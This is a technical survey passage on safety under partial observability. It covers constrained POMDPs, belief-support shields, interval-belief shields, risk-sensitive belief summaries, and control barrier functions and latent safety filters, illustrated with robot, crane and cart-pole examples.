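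This case is mild because the lift is always safe. Suppose instead that the lift carried a 10% risk of collision on dry days. A robot that remembered whether the floor was wet could still avoid every collision. If it kept only its position, every policy would cause 0.05 collisions per delivery, so no planner could meet the limit.

### Predicting costs as well as reward

A constrained POMDP makes such limits part of the problem. In the definition that *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives, each action has a reward and one or more non-negative costs $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and the expected total of each cost, measured from the initial belief, must stay below a threshold. The summary then needs one more condition for each cost:

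$$\mathbb{E}[c_i \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[c_i \mid z_t, a_t]$$

This is enough because, for any policy that uses the full history, a second policy that sees only the summary can achieve the same expected total reward and costs. The second policy picks each action as often as the first does, on average, when the summary has that value at that step. By self-prediction, both policies then produce the same joint distribution of summaries and actions at every step. Their totals match because the summary and action determine the expected reward and every expected cost. The second policy may have to act at random, as the robot does on wet days.

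A summary that predicts the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$ for one value of $\lambda$ avoids the extra conditions, but it can fail for other values. Suppose an action earns 10 with an expected cost of 0.1 after one history, and earns 8 at no cost after another. With $\lambda = 20$, the penalized reward is 8 in both cases, so a summary can merge the histories. With $\lambda = 40$, it is 6 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the summary must distinguish them. A planner that adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy meets its cost limit therefore needs a summary that predicts reward and cost separately.

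*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) gives approximate information states separate error tolerances for the objective and the constraint. These tolerances may have to differ greatly, because an error of 0.05 is small compared with a reward of 10 but is five times the hospital's collision limit of 0.01.

The constraint limits the average risk from the initial belief, so the robot can take a 10% risk on some wet days. If a hospital applied the 0.01 limit after every history, the robot could use the ramp on only one wet day in ten, and the best reward would fall from 9.2 to 9.1.

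### Avoiding a state with certainty

Some requirements need less information than the belief contains. If an agent must avoid a bad state with probability one, it can discard the probabilities and keep only the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, take this result from earlier work by Junges, Jansen and Seshia. For any fixed policy, the probability of reaching a bad state from belief $b$ is

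$$\Pr\nolimits_b(\text{bad}) = \sum_s b(s) \Pr\nolimits_s(\text{bad})$$

This sum is zero exactly when $\Pr_s(\text{bad})$ is zero for every state with $b(s) > 0$. A policy that is safe from one belief is therefore safe from every belief with the same support. The same argument works for reaching a goal with probability one.

The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support $B'$ contains every state that the action could have reached from the old support $B$ and that could have produced the observation:

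$$B' = \{s' : O(o \mid s',a) > 0 \text{ and } T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\}$$

For example, a robot on a dark landing can be in one of three states: facing stairs, facing clear floor, or already fallen. If it drives towards stairs, it falls. If it drives across clear floor, it reaches another landing, where it may face either stairs or clear floor. Turning around switches it between facing stairs and facing clear floor. The robot can also scan what is ahead. When it faces stairs, the scanner always reports "edge". When it faces clear floor, the scanner usually reports "clear", but a shadow sometimes makes it report "edge".

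| Support | Can the robot safely drive? | Support after "edge" | Support after "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stairs, floor | no | stairs, floor | floor |
| floor | yes | floor | floor |
| stairs | no | stairs | impossible |

On a new landing, the robot has to scan and may drive only after a "clear" report. After an "edge" report, it can turn around and scan again, and if it keeps doing this it will eventually get a "clear" report. These rules are the same whether stairs lie ahead on one landing in two or one in a million.

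The support is no longer enough if the robot should also be quick. After an "edge" report, it can start by scanning again or by turning around. If half of all landings have stairs ahead and shadows cause 10% of scans of clear floor to report "edge", the probability of stairs is 0.91, so the robot should turn. If only one landing in a thousand has stairs ahead, the probability is about 0.01, so the robot should scan again. The support is the same in both cases. For this reason, *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) uses the full belief to minimize the cost of reaching a target with certainty.

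Conversely, a close approximation of the belief can drop possible states from its support. On a landing with a one-in-a-thousand chance of stairs, rounding the belief to the nearest hundredth sets that chance to zero. A particle filter with 1,000 independent samples also misses the stairs 37% of the time. Either error changes expected rewards only slightly if the rewards are moderate, but it leads the robot to treat driving as certainly safe.

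### The number of supports

A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, because each state can be in or out of the set and only the empty set is excluded. With three states there are seven, but the robot meets only four of them because it always notices a fall. In a different problem, nearly all the possible supports can occur. If a trolley is in one of 20 rooms and the agent can search the rooms in any order, any combination of rooms may remain unsearched, which gives more than a million supports.

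Aliased observations, which more than one state can produce, cause this growth. If each observation identified the state, every support would contain just one state. Carr and colleagues note that finding a policy that avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with certainty is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the model.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) makes the problem manageable with sub-shields that limit how many states a support can contain. With 50 states there are about $10^{15}$ possible supports, but only 20,875 of them contain three states or fewer.

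### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Carr and colleagues compute the winning supports, from which some policy can avoid every bad state and reach the goal with certainty. Their shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is also winning. It therefore keeps the agent out of dead ends as well as blocking immediately fatal actions.

The designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, because they only make the shield more cautious. But if the model omits a real transition, the guarantee no longer holds. If the aim is also to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because a policy might otherwise rely on one that does not exist.

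Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems with several reinforcement-learning methods. The table gives violations for one of them, REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
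|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Adding the belief support to the agent's input helped it learn but did not make it safe. The support describes where the agent might be, but the agent still has to work out where each action could lead. The shield often helped learning too. In a maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average.

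The shield had little effect on reward in a problem where the agent evades a faster robot, because most of the collisions it ruled out were very unlikely. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that blocking actions with such a small risk of collision could even reduce performance.

### When some risk is acceptable

If a designer accepts a small probability of harm, the support (the set of states with nonzero probability) is no longer enough. The agent also needs the probabilities, because the support treats a dangerous state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001.

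Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study systems that rely on a learned classifier to recognise their state. They assume the designer knows the dynamics exactly but has to estimate the classifier's error rates from labelled data. Their shield uses a confidence interval for each error rate and keeps a set that contains every belief consistent with the intervals and the history. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under every belief in the set.

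They work through an example with two states that never change. At the start, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at $\beta = 0.6$. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would put the probability at 0.73 and allow it.

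Computing the exact set of beliefs is intractable because its number of corners can grow exponentially over time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, called an envelope, by solving linear programs that bound the probability of each state. The envelope may contain beliefs that cannot occur. These can cause safe actions to be blocked, but they do not weaken the guarantee.

They compared five shields, running each setting 200 times. A run fails if the system reaches an unsafe state and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. TaxiNet is a simulated aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera, with 16 states and 16 observations. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states and only 3 observations. The table uses the setting with the fewest failures for each shield:

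| What the shield uses | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 8.5% / 91.5% | 1–2% / 98–99% |
| Belief support | blocks almost every run at the start | 1–2% / 98–99% |
| One estimated belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% | 8% / 86% |
| The envelope | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |

The support shield fails on TaxiNet because no support there is winning. The classifier makes so many kinds of mistakes that the states it cannot rule out need conflicting actions. The envelope prevents failures better than a single estimated belief does, but on Obstacle it completes only 14% of runs safely, compared with 32% for the single belief. On TaxiNet, it beats the sample of beliefs by two runs out of 200. A stuck run is harmless only if the system can stop safely, as an aircraft can on a taxiway but not in the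 air.

The envelope took too much computation on two other problems. In one, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations nearly identify the state, and every shield that was feasible to run completed 97–99% of runs safely. In the other, Refuel, the support shield also took too much computation because there were too many reachable supports.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each allowed action is safe with probability at least $\beta$ and safe actions always keep the system in the safe set, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is $\beta^H$. At 0.95, the highest threshold tested, this probability is only 0.36 over the 20 steps of TaxiNet. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.99 over the same 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9995.

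Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, instead build a probability limit into a planner that uses a learned belief. The planner keeps a margin from each constraint and widens the margin when an observation is surprising. Their safety lemma asks for a margin of at least one standard deviation of the predicted state, scaled by how steeply the constraint changes. This is too little for a strict limit. With one Gaussian variable and a linear constraint, a prediction exactly at that margin still violates the constraint 16% of the time. (Whether a check on a learned state holds for the physical system is a further problem.)

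### Guarantees without probabilities

Sometimes a designer knows how large a disturbance can be but not how likely it is. For this case, *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) assumes only that each uncertain quantity lies in a known set, and looks for the controller with the best worst-case outcome. Its "sufficiently informative function" is the counterpart of a sufficient statistic. One such function gives the set of all states consistent with the history.

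Suppose a crane is between 2 and 4 metres along a track, and wind can shift it by up to 0.5 metres per move. After a command to move 1 metre forward, it must be between 2.5 and 5.5 metres. A sensor accurate to 0.5 metres then reads 5.2, which puts the crane between 4.7 and 5.7, so combining the two ranges leaves 4.7 to 5.5. If there is a wall at 7 metres, the next forward move must be shorter than 1 metre to be sure of not hitting it. The controller only needs to remember the two ends of the range, however long the history is.

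This is enough for avoiding a wall but not for limiting the worst possible total cost. Suppose the history leaves two possible states, and the cost so far depends on which one is true:

| True state | Cost so far | Further cost of plan X | Further cost of plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Plan X is better than plan Y because its worst-case total cost is 5, compared with 7 for Y. A controller that remembers only that the state is A or B would compare the worst-case further costs, 4 for X and 2 for Y, and choose Y. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) therefore uses the set of possible pairs of state and accumulated cost. An agent that minimises expected cost doesn't have this problem, because the cost so far adds the same amount to every plan's expected total.

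*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) shows that an agent can learn an approximate summary of this kind from output data, without knowing the dynamics, with a bounded loss of performance. That bound does not guarantee that the crane avoids the wall. If the learned range could be off by 0.1 metres, the crane would have to stay a further 0.1 metres away.

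### When part of a budget is spent

Suppose a robot inspects a leaking pipe, and its electronics fail if its total radiation dose exceeds 7 units. A direct route to the next job adds 4 units and a longer route adds 1. After one history the robot has absorbed 2 units, and after another it has absorbed 5. Its beliefs about its position and the pipe are the same in both cases. The direct route is safe after the first history, when it brings the total dose to 6 units, but not after the second, when it brings the total to 9.

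The belief describes only the present state of the world, which doesn't include the dose already absorbed unless the designer adds it. If the robot carries a dosimeter, the designer can fix this by adding one number, the running total. Any state with a total above 7 then counts as bad, and a shield based on supports can enforce the budget. This makes the model larger. Refuel, for example, has 344 states, one for each combination of 49 grid cells and seven fuel levels, plus a failure state.

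A belief that correctly predicts each dose is enough for a limit on the expected total dose, as the argument for constrained POMDPs shows. But the average total dose can be 6 even when many runs exceed 7.

Without a dosimeter, the robot doesn't know its running total. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that the summary must then contain the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. Keeping a separate distribution for each would lose the connection between them. Suppose the leak is strong or weak with equal probability, and each visit adds 4 units if it is strong and 1 if it is weak. After one visit, the robot considers a second:

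| Summary | Possible totals after the second visit | Probability of exceeding 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | 8 or 2 | 0.50 |
| Separate distributions, treated as independent | 8, 5, 5 or 2 | 0.25 |

The separate distributions halve the apparent risk because they allow a strong leak on one visit and a weak leak on the other. With several budgets, the agent needs a running total for each, as in *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018).

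### Aversion to risk

An agent can also be averse to large losses without having a fixed limit. In Bäuerle and Rieder's model, it minimises the expected value of $U(C)$, where $C$ is the total cost and $U$ is an increasing function. If $U$ curves upwards, one very bad run counts for more than several slightly bad ones. In general, the agent again needs the joint distribution of hidden state and accumulated cost (and, if it discounts future costs, the current step). When it can observe the costs, the belief and the running total are enough.

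The exponential function $U(C) = e^{\theta C}$ with $\theta > 0$ allows a smaller summary. Since $e^{\theta(\text{past} + \text{future})}$ is the product of $e^{\theta\,\text{past}}$ and $e^{\theta\,\text{future}}$, the past cost acts only as a weight on each hidden state. Without discounting, the agent can update a modified belief $\hat b$ by

$$\hat b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\theta c(s,a)}\, \hat b(s)$$

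This is the ordinary belief update with an extra factor for cost. If the cost is the same in every hidden state, the factor cancels and $\hat b$ is the ordinary belief.

In the example without a dosimeter, the ordinary belief after one visit still gives a strong leak a probability of 0.5. With $\theta = 0.5$, the weights are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for a strong leak and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ for a weak one, so the modified belief gives a strong leak 0.82. A strong leak gets extra weight because the robot would already have absorbed one large dose, which would make another more harmful, and not because the robot has learned anything new about the leak.

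This changes what the robot should do. Suppose it could take another route with a guaranteed dose of 3.3 instead of making the second visit. The visit has an expected dose of 2.5, so an agent that minimises expected dose would choose the visit. With the exponential objective but the ordinary belief, the visit seems as bad as a guaranteed dose of 3.0, so the robot would still choose it. With the modified belief, the visit is as bad as a guaranteed dose of 3.7, so the robot correctly takes the other route.

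In *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, James, Baras and Elliott (1994) had already derived a cost-weighted summary of this kind and proved it sufficient for the exponential objective. They also studied two limits. As the aversion to risk goes to zero, the problem becomes ordinary control for expected cost. As the noise goes to zero, with the penalty on cost scaled up to match, it becomes a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. The summary for that game assigns each possible state the highest value, over all paths that end there, of the accumulated cost minus a penalty for the size of the disturbances the path requires. In *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, Baras and James (1994) developed the corresponding framework for systems with finitely many states.

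## When does a safety check on a compressed state hold for the real system?

A shield based on belief supports needs a model whose states and transitions the designer can list. A robot arm that works from camera images has no such model, and it is hard to write down which positions of an open bag of sweets lead to a spill. Designers therefore often check safety on a learned representation. The result may not hold for the physical system, because the encoder may have discarded information that safety depends on.

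### Barrier functions

Let $h(x)$ be a safety function, which is non-negative exactly when the physical state $x$ is safe. A controller could keep $h$ from becoming negative by never letting it decrease, but a robot ten metres from a wall could then never move towards the wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a less restrictive condition. It lets $h$ decrease, but more and more slowly as $h$ approaches zero:

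$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general version replaces $\alpha h$ with any suitable increasing function of $h$.) Under this condition $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall with speed $v$, and $h$ is its distance $d$ from the wall. The condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second at half a metre. A safety filter enforces this condition by replacing each of the task controller's actions with the closest action that satisfies it. If the controller outputs 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged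 at 2 metres from the wall and halves it at half a metre.

Distance works as a barrier here only because the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy robot close to the wall may be moving too fast to stop, so its barrier must also account for braking distance.

### Filters on a learned representation

A latent safety filter does the same job using a learned representation $z$. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. They trained a latent world model on recorded images and actions, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ whose output is negative when an image shows a spill.

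The filter also has to recognise states that are not yet failures but will lead to one whatever the robot does. For example, the arm may already have jerked the bottom of the bag upwards. The filter uses a value that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the next representation that the world model predicts. $V(z)$ is negative if the robot has failed or, according to the model, can no longer avoid failing. When $V$ reaches zero, a safety policy takes over from the task policy. Nakamura and colleagues report 63.6% fewer safety failures than with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

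Switching to the safety policy can prevent the spill but also stop the arm from lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the learned value as a barrier and changes each action as little as possible. An ordinary classifier works badly for this because its output is nearly constant over safe states and drops sharply at failure, so the filter can't distinguish risky actions from safe ones until the last moment. The method penalises steep changes in the classifier's output and trains the value on actions from both the task policy and the safety policy. On the real arm, 80% of runs completed the task safely, compared with 38% with switching.

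Both filters depend on the world model's predictions of the future, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also notes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution for $V$ would assure safety only in the robot's representation of the world.

### A hidden variable that rules out every certificate

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, examine when this assurance extends to the physical system. Let $E$ be the encoder, so that $z = E(x)$. A function $\varphi$ of the representation is a safety certificate if

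$$\varphi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable state } x$$

The physical state is then safe whenever $\varphi$ is non-negative. The fiber over $z$ is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to $z$. A certificate has a single value on each fiber, which can't exceed the safety of any reachable state there. If $h$ is constant within every fiber, the encoder has discarded nothing that matters for safety.

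Their main example has two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = c x_2 + u$$

$$\dot x_2 = -a x_2 + b x_1$$

The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so $z = x_1$, and the safety function is $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$ with $\ell > 0$. For example, $x_1$ could be the position of an arm on camera and $x_2$ the excess temperature of its motor, which the camera does not show.

Now set $c = 0$, make $a$ negative and let the controller do nothing, so $u = 0$. The hidden variable $x_2$ then has three properties. It is invisible because it never affects $x_1$. It is unstable because any excess grows by itself. It is also unboundedly harmful, because $h$ keeps falling as $x_2$ grows. With $a = -1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, compare two runs that both start at $x_1 = 0$:

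| Time | Representation in both runs | $h$ if $x_2$ starts at 0 | $h$ if $x_2$ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −19 |

No certificate exists for this system. Any candidate $\varphi$ has some finite value $\varphi(0)$. In the second run, the representation stays at 0 while $h = 1 - 0.05e^t$ falls without bound, so $h$ eventually falls below $\varphi(0)$. The candidate then overstates the safety of a reachable state. This holds however the designer chose $\varphi$, so further training or recalibration of the check cannot help.

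No monitor that uses only the representation and the control input can detect the failure either. Its output at any time depends only on the record of $z$ and $u$ up to then, which is identical in the two runs, so it raises an alarm in both or in neither. If it raises no alarm, it misses the failure, and if it raises one, the alarm is false in the run where $h$ stays at 1.

Checking the world model's predictions does not help, because the latent model $\dot z = u$ is exactly right. The function $1 - z$ satisfies the barrier condition on that model and stays at 1 while the physical system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The only remedy is to change what the encoder keeps. The data-rate theorem supports this, since it requires a link to carry bits about every unstable direction, and this encoder carries none about $x_2$. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy have demonstrated failures on real robots caused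 by missing safety information.

All three properties are necessary for this argument. If $c$ is not zero, the hidden variable affects how the representation changes, and a monitor can compute $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. This may be impractical if $c$ is small. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.1 in measuring $\dot z$ becomes an error of 10 in $x_2$. If $a$ is positive, $x_2$ stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does.

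To see what happens when the harm is bounded, replace the safety function with

$$h = 1 - x_1 - \ell \tanh(x_2)$$

The function $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, so $\varphi(z) = 1 - z - \ell$ never exceeds $h$ and is a certificate. The hidden variable is still unobserved and unstable, but it can now lower $h$ by at most $\ell$. With $\ell = 0.5$, $\varphi(0) = 0.5$, so the system is safe at $z = 0$ however large $x_2$ becomes.

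But the certificate rejects every representation between 0.5 and 1, even when $x_2$ is negative and the state is safe. With $\ell = 2$, a certificate still exists, but $\varphi(0) = -1$, so it can't certify $z = 0$.

### The two margins

When a certificate is possible, the designer needs to know how much true safety can differ from the latent barrier's value. Mootz and colleagues split this difference into one margin for errors in the latent model and another for information the encoder discards.

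The margin for model error comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Suppose the latent model's prediction of $\dot z$ is never wrong by more than $\gamma$, which they call forward conjugacy. Let $\varphi$ be a latent barrier whose slope is at most $L$, and let the controller enforce the barrier condition on the latent model. The model error can then lower the rate of change of $\varphi$ by at most $L\gamma$, so in the real system

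$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(z) \ge -\alpha\varphi(z) - L\gamma$$

When $\varphi$ equals $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and $\varphi$ can't fall further, so a run that starts above this level stays above it. We call $\sigma = L\gamma/\alpha$ the margin.

This limits how far the barrier can fall, but true safety still varies within each fiber. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state $x_z$ in each fiber and measure the largest drop in safety from there:

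$$D(z) = \sup_{x \text{ reachable},\ E(x) = z} \big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big)$$

They call this the fiber defect, and it serves as the fiber margin. States that are safer than the reference state add nothing to it. The barrier also has to be calibrated, meaning that $\varphi(z) \le h(x_z)$ for every reachable representation. Then

$$h(x) \ge h(x_z) - D(z) \ge \varphi(z) - D(z) \ge -(\sigma + \bar D)$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest fiber margin over all reachable representations. The first inequality is the definition of the fiber margin, the second is calibration, and the third uses the lower limit on $\varphi$.

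The final bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't keep it safe. To guarantee safety, the designer must subtract $\sigma + \bar D$ from the barrier and have the controller enforce the barrier condition on the result. If the controller can do this, $\varphi$ stays at or above $\bar D$ in any run that starts there, and $h$ stays non-negative. But the designer must check the condition again for the lowered barrier, because actions that satisfied the old condition may not satisfy the new one.

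### A stable hidden variable can still be dangerous

Mootz and colleagues apply the bound to their two-variable system with $a = 0.8$, $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$. The hidden variable is now stable. The initial value of $x_2$ is between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact, so $\sigma = 0$. The representation $z$ starts at 0.5 and stays there, so the latent barrier $\varphi(z) = 1 - z$ also stays at 0.5.

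The reference state has $x_2 = 0$ and a true safety of 0.5, which matches the barrier. Over time $x_2$ approaches $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so it never exceeds its highest starting value of 0.8. The fiber margin is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so true safety is guaranteed only to be at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. This guarantee is tight, because a run that starts at $x_2 = 0.8$ has a true safety of exactly 0.1.

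Making the hidden variable less stable increases the margin without changing the barrier:

| $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber margin | Latent barrier | Guaranteed true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | 0.5 | none |

At $a = 0.25$, the hidden variable is stable and the fiber margin is finite, but the physical system becomes unsafe while the latent barrier stays at 0.5. Stability ensures that a finite correction exists, but the designer still has to work out its size.

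A general bound on this correction needs only a few constants. Suppose the hidden variables start within a distance $V_0$ of zero, any two values of them converge at a rate of at least $a$, and the visible variables push them away from zero with a strength of at most $\kappa$. Then they always stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero. If $h$ changes at a rate of at most $L_V$ within a fiber,

$$\bar D \le 2L_V\left(V_0 + \frac{\kappa}{a}\right)$$

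This also holds for nonlinear systems if one set of coordinates separates the visible variables from the hidden ones. The bound can be loose. When $a = 0.8$, it is $2 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.625) = 1.425$, while the actual margin is 0.4. A designer who relied on the bound would conclude that true safety might fall to −0.925, although it never falls below 0.1.

### A test for linear systems

Information missing from the current representation may affect later ones. For example, an encoder might keep a car's position and discard its speed, but the speed soon affects the position. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give an exact condition that accounts for this.

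Let the system be $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with $z = Cx$, and let $h$ be a constant plus $w^\top x$. Two states that differ by $d$ have the same representation forever if $CA^k d = 0$ for every $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The controller then gives both the same input, so their difference follows $\dot d = Ad$ whatever that input is. The test has three steps:

1. Find all the hidden directions, which are those with $CA^k d = 0$ for every $k$.
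2. Among these, find the directions in which differences grow over time.
3. Check that $w^\top d = 0$ for each of the growing directions.

If the system passes the test, the safety function is safety-detectable. Safety-detectability requires only the hidden part that safety depends on to decay on its own, whereas ordinary detectability requires this of everything hidden. For example, it allows a hidden counter to grow forever if the counter has no effect on safety. The test doesn't require a controller or a barrier, so a designer can run it before training either one.

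If $h$ is safety-detectable, the fiber margin is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers to the physical system with a finite margin. If it is not, no continuous certificate exists. The result relies on several assumptions:

- The set of starting states is bounded, and so is the visible part of the state throughout every run.
- Each hidden mode either grows or decays exponentially, with no borderline cases.
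- The controller is a sufficiently smooth function of the current representation.
- For the impossibility half, the starting set contains a small ball around some state from which $h$ never rises above a fixed limit.

The proof of impossibility compares the run from that state with two others, which start slightly to either side of it along a hidden direction in which differences grow. All three runs have the same representation at every moment. As the outer runs diverge, one gets safer and the other less safe by the same growing amount. A certificate's value would have to stay below the less safe run's safety level and so become arbitrarily negative. But the representation stays within a bounded region, where a continuous function can't fall without limit.

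Without the limit on $h$, a system could fail the test and still have a certificate. This happens in the two-variable system with $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, where a controller could quickly move $x_1$ to −1 and hold it there. From any start near zero, $x_2$ would then fall forever and $h$ would rise forever, so every run would become safer without bound. In the motor example, this would mean that no temperature is too cold, which is rarely true of real equipment.

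Borderline modes need separate treatment because a steady push can move them arbitrarily far. This happens in the two-variable system at $a = 0$, where $x_2$ grows linearly.

The assumption that the visible part stays bounded also matters. If $c \ne 0$, the two-variable system has no hidden directions and passes the test even when $x_2$ is unstable by itself. The controller must then keep $x_2$ bounded for the assumption to hold. The barrier depends only on the current $z$, so the fiber margin must cover the whole range of $x_2$, even though an agent with memory could estimate $x_2$ and use a smaller margin.

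### Balancing a pole on a moving cart

Mootz and colleagues also simulate a pole-balancing cart on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. The safety function is $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position, so the cart is safe while it is on the track.

The first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two quantities and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can be exact. If the pole is upright and still while the cart is rolling, the representation and the force stay at zero as the cart rolls away. The linear test doesn't apply because the cart's motion is a borderline mode, but the direct argument still does. States with the same representation can have arbitrarily low safety values, so no certificate exists.

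They compared two runs in which the pole starts at the same tilt of 0.1 radians. In one, the cart starts at rest in the centre. In the other, it starts 1.5 metres to one side and moves outwards at half a metre per second. The two latent histories are identical, but the centred cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds, while the off-centre cart leaves the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The controller applies the same force in both runs, so the distance between the carts at time $t$ is exactly $1.5 + 0.5t$ metres. When the off-centre cart reaches the edge, the other is only about 0.4 metres from the centre. An alarm that went off in time for the off-centre cart would be more than seven seconds early for the centred one.

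In a second experiment, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders that compress the four physical variables into two numbers, using recorded runs of an expert controller. All the encoders learned to predict their own next values and to imitate the expert. For half of them, the training loss also included a safety readout, which rewarded the encoder for making the cart's position recoverable from those two numbers.

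| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in imitating the expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber margin | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

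Both groups imitated the expert as closely as the random noise in the expert's actions allowed. One encoder without the readout let the cart leave the track, so Mootz and colleagues excluded it from the final count.

For each remaining encoder, they built a barrier from the recovered position and lowered the barrier until it no longer overstated safety at any visited state. They call the bound non-vacuous if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two estimated margins. Otherwise, the bound doesn't certify any state as safe. Latent-model error would have been a poor guide to choosing an encoder, because it was slightly higher on average in the group that did better.

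Raising the barrier's rate $\alpha$ lets more safety-readout encoders pass, because it shrinks the margin needed to cover model error. Of the 30 safety-readout encoders, 3 had a non-vacuous bound at $\alpha = 1$, 19 at $\alpha = 2$, 29 at $\alpha = 4$ and all 30 at $\alpha = 8$. None of the other encoders had one at any of these rates. The table uses $\alpha = 4$.

These counts do not measure how safely the controllers behaved. All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track in the evaluation runs, because they had learned to imitate an expert that does. With the excluded encoder, the barrier failed on one run, where the cart reached the edge of the track while the barrier was still at 0.26.

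The estimated fiber margins are also uncertain. Mootz and colleagues looked for visited states with nearly equal representations but different safety, separately searched along each fiber for less safe states, and kept the larger estimate. Either search can miss dangerous states or include unreachable ones, so the results do not certify any encoder. The method also counts some of the variation in safety twice, because the lowered barrier already accounts for the visited states, so the result of zero out of 29 may be too pessimistic.

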